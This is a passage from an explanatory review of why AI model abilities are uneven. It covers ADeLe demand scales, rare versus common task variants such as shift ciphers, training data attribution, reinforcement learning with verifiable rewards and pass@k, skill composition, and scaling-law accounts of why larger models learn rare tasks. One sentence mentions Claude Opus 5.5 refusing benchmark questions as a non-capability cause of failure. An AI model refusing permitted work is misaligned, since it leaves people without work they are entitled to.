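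*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses the ADeLe scales, explains that item response theory bases a question's difficulty on how a group of test-takers answered it, while ADeLe bases it on a fixed rubric. Standard item response theory therefore can't predict results on a question that nobody has answered, and its estimates may shift whenever researchers add new models. Such shifts matter less when the test-takers are people, because the abilities of a human population change slowly.

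Factor analysis, another of these methods, starts with correlations between scores on different tests. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, a single general factor can account for most of the differences between models. The supplement describes two such studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the studies disagree mainly because they used different samples of models.

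Even a very strong general factor would not explain why a model is better at some tasks than others. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on proofs, and 20, 30 and 40 on counting mugs. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. But every model is 50 points better at proofs. Factor analysis cannot explain this gap because it uses correlations, which ignore the difference between the average scores on the two tests.

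### Does a low ability explain a failure?

ADeLe calculates a model's abilities from its right and wrong answers, so one can object that its explanations are empty. Saying that a model failed because its second ability was too low may sound like saying that a runner lost because she is slow, when the only evidence that she is slow is that she lost.

Zhou and colleagues reply that the abilities and demands also apply to questions the model has not yet seen. If we know from earlier races that the runner is slow, we can predict that she will lose the next one. We can also ask what would happen if an ability were different. For example, they argue that if the DeepSeek model's quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, its GSM8K score would barely change, but if that ability fell to 1, the score would drop a lot.

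This answers the circularity objection in principle, but the evidence for it is weaker than the prediction results suggest. The random forest did not use the ability levels, so its success shows only that the demand ratings are informative. The claim about GSM8K is deduced from the model's profile, and nobody tested it by lowering the model's quantitative reasoning. Researchers could test such claims more easily by rewriting questions to raise one demand while keeping the others the same.

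The supplement does include a predictor that uses the ability levels. It turns the gap between each ability *aᵢ* and demand *dᵢ* into a chance of success, using the same S-shaped formula as item response theory, and then averages the chances. One version takes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers:

predicted success = [ *σ*(*a*₁ − *d*₁) × … × *σ*(*aₙ* − *dₙ*) ]^(1/*n*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

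In the example with four abilities, the gaps are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their geometric mean is 52%. (The full formula also has a term for guessing, omitted here.) So the formula predicts roughly even odds for a question the model was supposed to fail. In the verbal explanation, the weakest ability decides the result, but in the formula, strong abilities partly make up for it. With 18 abilities instead of four, a single shortfall would matter even less.

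The best of the three versions had an AUROC of 0.757 on the same questions used to estimate the abilities. That is well below the 0.839 of the random forest, which ignored the abilities. It is still respectable for a formula that needs no training, and it suggests that the ability levels contain real information. But it does not establish that a particular low ability caused a particular failure.

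Some failures, such as Claude Opus 5.5's refusals in *Humanity's First Exam*, may also have causes other than a lack of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which also draws on ADeLe, is about measuring models' propensities, or what they tend to do.

More seriously, ADeLe can't explain why models often failed one of the close variants in that benchmark and passed the rest. Zhou and colleagues note that two very similar phrasings of a question would usually get the same demand levels, even if a model answered them differently. ADeLe would then predict the same result for both.

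### Do human scales fit AI models?

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that giving AI systems tests designed for people risks treating them as if they were human. It presents ADeLe as an alternative because ADeLe rates questions from existing AI benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also avoid assuming that abilities that correlate in people will correlate in models.

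The levels still reflect roughly how many people could answer a question, though. This could be a problem if different things are hard for models, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the order of difficulty was nearly reversed. The order mostly wasn't reversed in the ADeLe questions. Zhou and colleagues looked at the questions on which a given demand was the highest or tied for highest, and found that models did worse as the demand rose on every scale except spatial and physical reasoning. They attribute the exception to the small number of questions that test this ability.

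Two findings suggest that GPT-4o did not simply give high ratings to questions it found hard itself, which could have explained why its results were the easiest to predict. When Zhou and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rate the questions instead, the predictions were about as good and GPT-4o was still the most predictable. GPT-4o's failures also had almost no link, on average, to the questions on which its ratings differed from those of the human raters.

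The human scales probably fit better because many of the questions come from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, which are written to challenge people. A puzzle about mugs that almost anyone can solve would presumably get low ratings on any such scale, and ADeLe would wrongly predict that models would usually solve it.

Zhou and colleagues expect to add new scales, including some for images, but difficulty that depends on how a model splits words into tokens would be hard to include. They designed the demand levels to be the same for every model. Yet models had more trouble finding a letter inside a long token, and different models can split the same word into different tokens. A question about the position of a letter may therefore be harder for one model than for another, and no single demand level could be right for both.

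## What the training text and the rewards explain

ADeLe describes what a question demands but not how a model acquired its abilities. The simplest explanation is that models are good at tasks that were common in their training. This is hard to test because common tasks are often also easy. A fair test needs two equally hard tasks, one more common than the other.

### Common and rare versions of a task

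In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found such tasks in shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" There are 25 possible shifts, and the same method decodes them all, but three are much more common than the rest in C4, a public collection of web text. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1 as an example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13.

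McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at every shift, telling the models which shift to use and giving an example. GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 got 21% right with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

Difficulty can't explain the gap between shifts of 2 and 3, since a shift of 2 takes slightly less counting. Tokenization is an unlikely cause too, because both models could spell 1,000 one-token words almost perfectly. Task frequency, the share of the training data in which a task occurs, does differ between the two shifts. But it fits less well with GPT-4 doing better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training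 text may have contained a different mix of documents than C4.

GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which appears in C4 about 150 times less often. The difficulty of sorting backwards does not seem to explain this gap, because GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, with 82% and 80% correct, and those two orders appear in C4 about equally often.

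The probability of the answer mattered as well. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, but only 13% of strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer fits a coded message, so the first factor alone should determine the answer. But a model estimates that factor imperfectly, so several answers remain possible, and the second factor then favours the most ordinary text. In one case, GPT-4 decoded a remark about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Su and colleagues suspected a similar bias in the models that read "cirto" as "grito". This kind of bias may also affect counting. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered 30 for a list of 29, and 30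 appears more often in text than 29.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for a model than common ones of the same complexity, not that models are unable to do rare tasks. They asked for answers without any step-by-step reasoning.

### How much of the effect remains

The probability of an answer can make a large difference to accuracy even in reasoning models, whose training rewards correct answers as well as good predictions. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found this when they repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. On the cipher task, the model's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

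The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared in o1. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters, a rare request, only 3% of the time. The figures for o1 were 100% and 99.9%. But differences in difficulty can't be measured when a model nearly always succeeds, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder, and the effect returned. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but when the sentences were improbable, it did worse with 12, the rarer shift.

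The model also wrote far more reasoning for the rare acronyms than for the common ones, although it got nearly all of both right. So a model can need more computation for rare tasks without scoring lower on them. This might partly explain why Gemini 4 Carbon's score dropped sharply on algorithmic questions at low effort, but *Humanity's First Exam* didn't compare common tasks with rare ones.

More recent studies find that the frequency of words and phrasings still matters, though not everywhere. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests grammar with sentences that contain common or rare words. When six models answered yes-or-no questions, their average accuracy on one passive construction fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest, and on causative sentences it fell from 93.1% to 83.9%. Scoring seven models by the probabilities they gave the sentences showed a similar drop for the passive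 but none for the causative. *FreqBLiMP* attributes this pattern to how rare words interact with particular constructions. A general loss of grammatical knowledge would not produce it.

*Adam's Law* (2026) reports that models do better at mathematics and translation when a request uses more common wording. Its theorems show, under certain assumptions, that models predict common wording better. The evidence that common wording also improves answers comes from experiments, and the paper calls its explanation of how better prediction leads to better answers a hypothesis.

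### Tracing an answer back to documents

Counting how often a task occurs requires deciding in advance which text is relevant to it. Training data attribution starts instead from a model's answer and looks for the documents that made it likely. The obvious method is to remove a document, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

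influence of *x* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* is a training document, *f* is the log-probability of the answer and *L* is the loss. The gradient ∇*L* describes how the loss on the document changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian, *H*, is a matrix that describes how quickly the loss over all the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Together, ∇*L* and *H* give the direction and distance the parameters would move if the document counted slightly more in training. The gradient ∇*f* converts that movement into a change in the answer's log-probability.

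Suppose a model had a single parameter, with ∇*L* = −1, *H* = 4 and ∇*f* = 2. The influence would be −2 × ¼ × (−1) = 0.5. It is positive, so giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely.

For a model with seven billion parameters, the full matrix would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document, so ranking the whole pretraining set for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself.

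*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a sample of five million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. It studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics questions of two kinds. Both models calculated slopes between points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations.

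The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, it appeared twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Ruis and colleagues did find the result of a step in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

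The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for finding a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly drew on separate sets of documents. So did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, so superficial similarity is unlikely to explain why the mathematical questions shared documents.

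So these models seem to have learned a procedure for slopes from text about slopes. The approximations weaken this conclusion somewhat, because Ruis and colleagues ignored later fine-tuning and treated the attention parts of the model as fixed. The most influential documents may also be missing from the sample. To check the method, Ruis and colleagues removed high-scoring documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained a model. This reduced its accuracy more than removing random documents did.

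The cipher results seem to conflict with those of Ruis and colleagues. A general procedure for shifting letters would have worked for a shift of 2 as well as a shift of 3, yet GPT-4 did not apply one. Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of mathematics that their models already got right at least 80% of the time, so their results suggest how models learn some tasks well, but not why they fail to learn others.

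### Changing the training text

Researchers can test the effect of training text more directly by training small models on text they control. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) used data produced by simple algorithms and found that particular kinds of data improved particular algorithmic skills.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied task frequency itself. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems, which a program had turned into stories about subjects such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In pretraining, one story setting was common and appeared with problems of up to 20 operations, while another was rare and appeared only with problems of two operations. They varied how rare the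 second setting was, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, half of it on problems in that setting.

The models did not learn to handle the rare setting when it made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but they did much better when it made up 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. This is stronger evidence than the cipher results because the researchers changed only the frequency. It suggests that a little exposure can be enough if rewards build on it later. But the 1% figure comes from tiny models and one artificial task, so we can't use it to estimate how much exposure a large model needs.

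### Skills that a program can check

Rewards can also make a model uneven by giving it more practice at some tasks than others. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that this drives jaggedness. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and have a program score each one. Mathematics and code meet these conditions, so models improve at them quickly and may surpass the best experts. Creative and strategic work doesn't meet them, so progress there depends on imitating people or on skills carrying over from other tasks.

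This fits Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis better than it fits the coffee mugs. A program can check the number of mugs without steam if the correct count is known, and software can draw any number of pictures with known counts. Letter counting is even easier to check. But even if a program could score a task, no one may have trained a model on it.

Karpathy seems to recognise this. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". With that addition, his account can cover the mugs, because companies may have put less effort into practice with such pictures. But the addition makes his account much harder to test. If a model is weak at a checkable task, one can always suppose that its makers left that task out of its practice, and outsiders can seldom find out.

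### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Even where a company did reward a skill, the training may not have created it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program typically scores an attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they argued that this training mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve.

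They compared models before and after this training by pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, with *k* far larger than the 4 in *Humanity's First Exam*. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Training can make a model more accurate on a single try but able to solve fewer problems when it gets many tries. Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on one try rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the pretrained model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of about 96%, while the trained model's average is 50%.

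Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B. The versions trained with rewards did better at mathematics with one try per problem, but the pretrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, the largest pretrained model led by about nine points at 128 tries. Tests of coding and of mathematics with pictures gave similar results.

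Lucky guesses could inflate such scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and it had reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of them. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the pretrained model when the researchers made its answers equally varied. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger one solved more problems than its pretrained version at every number of tries.

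If Yue and colleagues are right, pretraining determines which problems a model can solve at all, and rewards determine which of those it solves reliably. But the total number of problems a model can solve may fall even when training makes some new ones solvable, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems. Some that the pretrained model had failed to solve in 256 tries became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable, and these losses increased as training went on. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the pretrained model's level on difficult benchmarks.

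*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning tends to erase solutions that the pretrained model reached only rarely. A method that protected these rarely solved problems did better mainly because the model could still solve more of them after training. The evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems that much larger models can solve. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied it directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on one try kept improving. *Ring-Zero* concludes that training first uncovers dormant abilities and then sharpens them, and that pretraining sets a rigid upper limit. The measurements support the two phases better than they support the limit, because a score may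 also stop rising when few unsolved problems remain in the test or when the training problems have become too easy.

### Practice at the right difficulty

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They pretrained small models on problems with two to ten operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right.

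On problems with up to ten operations, the training improved accuracy on one try but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only occasionally, also enabled models to solve harder problems, raising pass@128 by 42 percentage points in the best case. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not have this effect.

A model learns little from problems it never solves, because a reward can only reinforce a success that happens. It also learns little from problems it always solves. Zhang and colleagues argue that studies such as Yue's found no new skills because pretraining had already covered mathematics and code well, whereas studies of unfamiliar puzzles found large gains. This would mean that the effect of rewards depends on the training text. It would also explain why it works poorly to choose practice problems in proportion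 to how often they naturally occur. *Ring-Zero* estimates that 67.6% of real mathematics problems are easy enough to solve within about 4,000 tokens, and reports that training heavily on them stalls learning.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, add an explanation of the losses. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. When this second stage used mostly common digits, or all digits equally, the network's coverage shrank. When it used mostly rare digits, coverage grew at first but later fell as the network forgot the common ones. Networks that skipped the first stage did not lose coverage in this way.

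They also found that language models change surprisingly little during reinforcement learning. A linear approximation around the pretrained model often predicted the trained model's behaviour well. On their account, training mainly strengthens what a model already does easily. Hard problems take much longer to have an effect, and by then the model may have forgotten how to solve some of the easy ones. This forgetting can outweigh the gains in a familiar domain, but the model has little to forget in an unfamiliar one.

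*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a compatible result for arithmetic, where reinforcement learning changed the final distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of reasoning errors. If this holds more widely, rewards might help a model that has the right letter count internally but suppresses it in the last layers, as Datta and colleagues found in small models. They would do less for a model that lost the necessary detail when it first processed a picture. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the difference between text and vision.

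Part of the dispute is about what counts as a skill. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, pass@1024 will usually count the problem as solved, but a user would say the model can't do it. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a task of 20 independent steps 0.08% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Making old skills reliable can therefore look very much like adding a new one.

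### Combining skills

A model can learn two skills separately and still fail to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often brought models above 69% accuracy on individual mathematical skills, but they usually failed when a problem required two of those skills together. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model may need to see a few examples of combining skills before reinforcement learning can improve its ability to do so. The study used problems in which each calculation depended on the result of the previous one. If the model had first seen worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, the same training brought no improvement, although the model could do each part. The paper notes that this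 conflicts with work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

Practice at combining problems can also help models with longer combinations than they were trained on. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with four billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%.

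Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and could build expressions with shapes they had not seen. They learned expressions that split evenly into two parts, such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*), before those that nest one operation inside another. Among equally deep expressions, they had the most persistent trouble with those nested to the right, such as *a* − (*b* − (*c* − *d*)).

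So a model can be better at some problems than others within a single task with one reward, because the structure of a solution affects how easily the model learns it. Karpathy's distinction between checkable and uncheckable tasks can't explain this, since a program can check every Countdown answer in the same way.

### A theory of unequal optimisation pressure

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to describe the effects of text and rewards with one theory. A training update that reduces the loss may improve one skill a lot and another hardly at all. They represent skill *i* by a function *Cᵢ* of the parameters. If *g* is the gradient of the loss, the skill's share of an update is

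*Eᵢ* = |∇*Cᵢ* · *g*| / Σⱼ |∇*Cⱼ* · *g*|

A skill that the training text and rewards barely cover gets a small share of each training update. Shu and Wei add up each skill's shares over training, giving more weight to larger updates, and argue that unequal totals must produce unequal gains. They also argue that the combined total is limited, so favouring one skill leaves less for the others unless the skills have enough in common to improve together.

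These results assume that no update makes any skill worse, and that the gain from a given share stays between fixed limits. They are also less informative than they seem, because ∇*Cᵢ* · *g* already measures, to a first approximation, how much an update changes the skill. Saying that a skill with a larger share improves more in that update therefore nearly repeats the definition.

The main theorem also needs a stronger assumption, such as that the skill gained per unit of pressure stays constant throughout training. Suppose instead that training has two equal stages, and each unit of pressure adds two units of skill in the first stage but only one in the second. A skill that gets 70% of the pressure in the first stage and 10% in the second gains 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.5. Another that gets 30% and then 90% gains 0.3 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. The two skills gain the same amount even though their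 total shares of the pressure are 0.8 and 1.2, so the theorem's lower limit on jaggedness can fail.

The theory predicts that uneven shares early in training will predict uneven skills later better than model size does. Shu and Wei report no experiments. Testing the prediction would require measuring the shares during a real training run, and the result would depend on how researchers chose to divide performance into skills.

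### What frequency leaves unexplained

Few people can check whether the best models do better at tasks that are common in their training text. Companies seldom publish their training sets, so outsiders estimate task frequency from public collections such as C4. Ruis and colleagues could trace answers to their sources because several of them worked at Cohere. The practice problems used in post-training also matter, and C4 doesn't include them.

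Even with access to the training data, researchers would still have to decide what to count. The phrase "alphabetical order" appears 95,942 times in C4 and "reverse alphabetical order" 629 times, but a model can also learn sorting from an index or a list of names that contains neither phrase. The relevant examples for counting mugs are even harder to define, and might include captions that give a number of objects, pictures of steam, or any text that compares quantities.

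How common a task is depends on whether small variations of it count as separate tasks. Pig Latin moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", but for words that begin with a vowel, some people add "way", while others add "ay", "yay" or "hay". When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write in these variants, its accuracy ranged from 23% to 42% and tended to be higher for the more common ones. Task frequency could explain these differences only if the variants count as separate tasks, but if every such variant does, most tasks will be rare.

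Models' success at tasks that nobody has written down is harder to explain. No training document contained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the frequency of that task was zero. Its parts may have been common, but we can't predict from frequency alone when a model will combine familiar parts into something new. GPT-4 had presumably seen many explanations of how shift ciphers work. Counts of training examples don't explain why learning to undo shifts of 1 and 3 didn't also give it a method for undoing a shift of 2.

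## Why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones miss

Task frequency also can't explain why one model learns a rare task and another does not. In the cipher tests, GPT-4 could undo shifts of 1 and 3, but GPT-3.5 could not. GPT-4's size may have helped, but the two models differ in other ways too. To isolate the effect of size, researchers train a series of models on the same text and vary the number of parameters.

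### What the scaling law implies

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *L*₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is that due to limited training. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built to test its findings. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the team's method of fitting the formula is still widely used.

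With unlimited data, the third term disappears, but a small model of size *N*ₛ still has a loss of *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ₛ^*α*. Compare it with a larger model whose makers have balanced size against data to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less data. At the best balance, a small swap of this kind leaves the loss unchanged, which requires that

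*α* × *A*/*N*^*α* = *β* × *B*/*D*^*β*

The data term is therefore *α*/*β* times the size term, and the larger model's loss above *L*₀ is (1 + *α*/*β*) times its size term. The small model can never match it if

(larger size) / (smaller size) > (1 + *α*/*β*)^(1/*α*)

Hoffmann and colleagues reported exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, which give a ratio of about 10. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fit was poor. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped too early. Their corrected exponents are 0.3478 and 0.3658, for a ratio of 6.8. Changing either exponent by its standard error of 0.02 gives a ratio between 6.3 and 7.4.

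Under the corrected formula, a one-billion-parameter model could never get its loss below 2.17. A ten-billion-parameter model would reach 2.13 after about 200 billion tokens. A five-billion-parameter model, trained at the best balance of model size and data, would reach only 2.22, so the one-billion-parameter model could overtake it with enough data.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same law but quotes exponents of 0.46 and 0.51, which appear to be different quantities from the law's own exponents. In Hoffmann and colleagues' results, 0.46 is one method's estimate of how fast the best model size grows with computation, and 0.51 is another method's estimate of how fast the best amount of data grows. Huang and colleagues argue that loss falls faster with model size when data is unlimited than when computation is limited, but in the formula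 both losses fall with the same exponent, *α*. Their overall conclusion still holds, because the two losses differ only by the constant factor 1 + *α*/*β*, and a large enough difference in model size outweighs that factor.

No one can train on unlimited data, so the argument extrapolates from a formula, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may not hold that far. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a rival formula, which doesn't simply add the size and data terms, predicts the loss of larger models better in most tests. A different formula would change the figure of 6.8, but the argument would still hold as long as unlimited data left small models with a higher loss than large ones.

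The law describes average loss, so it implies that the larger model predicts some text better, but not which text. A model with lower average loss can also do worse on some tasks, as Chinchilla did. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters but less than a quarter of the training data. The law predicts Chinchilla's lower loss, since Gopher had too little training data for its size. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. But Gopher did better in four subjects, including college mathematics (37% against 32%) and formal logic (35.7% against 33.3%), and the law gives no way to predict which four.

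### Which features a model keeps

Huang and colleagues try to identify what the smaller model misses. They begin with a simplified network that learns many regression tasks, each of which consists in predicting some numbers from an input. A task depends on several features of the input, and some features matter more than others. They define the utility of a feature as

utility = task frequency × feature strength

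A feature's strength on a task is how much the loss on that task falls when the network captures the feature. The network passes everything through a layer with *w* dimensions, where *w* is the network's width. Huang and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest loss keeps only the *w* features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and the strength of each task's *j*th feature is 1/*j*². The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.2375, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which ranks fifth among the features of both tasks. A network of width 4 therefore learns none of the rare task, although it removes 87% of the loss on the common one. At width 5 it learns the rare task's first feature and removes 61% of that task's loss. The rare task's second feature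 has a utility of 0.0125 and ranks tenth.

If the narrow network trained on the rare task alone, it would keep the first four features and remove 87% of the loss. It fails when it trains on both tasks because the common task's features use up all of its width. A small change to the data would also help. If the rare task made up 6% of the examples, its first feature would have a utility of 0.06, just above the common task's fourth feature at 0.94/16 = 0.059, and the network of width 4 would learn it.

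A single ranking thus explains both why a model does one task better than another and why a larger model can do a task that a smaller one can't. It also explains why a network may learn a complex task later than a simpler one that is less common. The complex task has many features of similar strength, so no single feature has high utility.

Huang and colleagues tested the ranking on mixtures of 32 tasks. When each task had only one feature, a network of width *w* learned almost exactly the *w* most common tasks. In their main experiment, the losses of networks of different widths matched the predictions, and training up to ten times longer brought no improvement.

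The theory implies that a wider network trained on the same mixture keeps everything a narrower one does. It can therefore explain why Mistral-7B counted letters better than Llama-3.3-70B only by differences in their training. The theory also assumes that tasks share no features. Real tasks often do, and a model might learn a rare task easily if it had already learned most of what it needed from common ones.

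### Updating and forgetting

The ranking describes the best network of a given width, but training still has to find it. In one experiment, a task made up only 0.25% of the examples. Huang and colleagues argue that small networks fail to learn such rare tasks because of gradient interference, in which updates for other tasks undo what the network learned from an example of the rare task.

Common tasks change the network only as long as it still makes errors on them. If *δ* is the remaining loss on the common tasks, weighted by their frequency, and *μ* is the highest utility of any of their features, the size of their combined gradient is at most

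2√(*μδ*)

In the example, when a network uses a width of 4 for the common task, *δ* is 0.21 and the limit is 0.89. With a width of 20, *δ* falls to 0.046 and the limit to 0.42. A wide enough network can learn the common tasks so well that they hardly interfere with other tasks.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the forgetting with a single neuron that can point towards a common task, a rare task or somewhere in between. Let *θ* be its angle away from the common task. Each example of the rare task increases *θ* and each example of the common task reduces it. When *θ* is small, *G* updates for the common task in a row leave

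*θ* after *G* updates ≈ (1 − 2*η*)^*G* × *θ* at the start

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If *η* is 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of its angle after ten updates but only 13% after 100. The next rare example then has to start almost from the beginning. With two neurons, one can specialise in each task, and the rare task is safe.

To test this in the larger toy networks, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put many examples of it into one batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each of these batches and lost nearly all of it before the next. Wide networks kept some of what they had learned and added to it.

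### Tests in language models

Because it is hard to measure how often natural tasks appear in pretraining text, Huang and colleagues invented two tasks and mixed them into the pretraining text of OLMo models, whose code and data are public. They trained models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens.

For each task, the researchers picked 100 random tokens and secretly assigned them the numbers 0 to 99. One task was to compare the numbers of two tokens. In the example "address analyze pony", the word "pony" means that the number for "address" is lower than the number for "analyze". The other task was to add the two numbers and give the token for the last two digits of the sum. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model that had only memorised its training examples would fail. The frequency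 of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned tasks that appeared too rarely in the training text for smaller models to learn, and they also gave correct answers for pairs they had never seen. Only the larger models learned the addition rule, and only when trained at the higher frequencies. Because the models at each frequency were trained on the same text, this is much better evidence for an effect of size than a comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

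In a model that had learned the comparison task, Huang and colleagues also found a single direction in the first layer's activity that represented the order of the tokens. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the model's answer changed to match in 96% of cases. Larger models and models trained on more examples represented the order more clearly.

In the spacing experiment, models saw one comparison example in every batch, ten every ten batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches, so the total was always the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but models with longer gaps ended with a higher loss on the task, as one would expect if they forgot between examples.

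The result could have another cause. Training algorithms usually rescale or cap large updates, so a batch with 100 examples may not change a model as much as 100 batches with one example each. But longer gaps harmed narrow toy networks far more than wide ones, and the researchers could watch the narrow ones forget. Interference explains both observations more easily.

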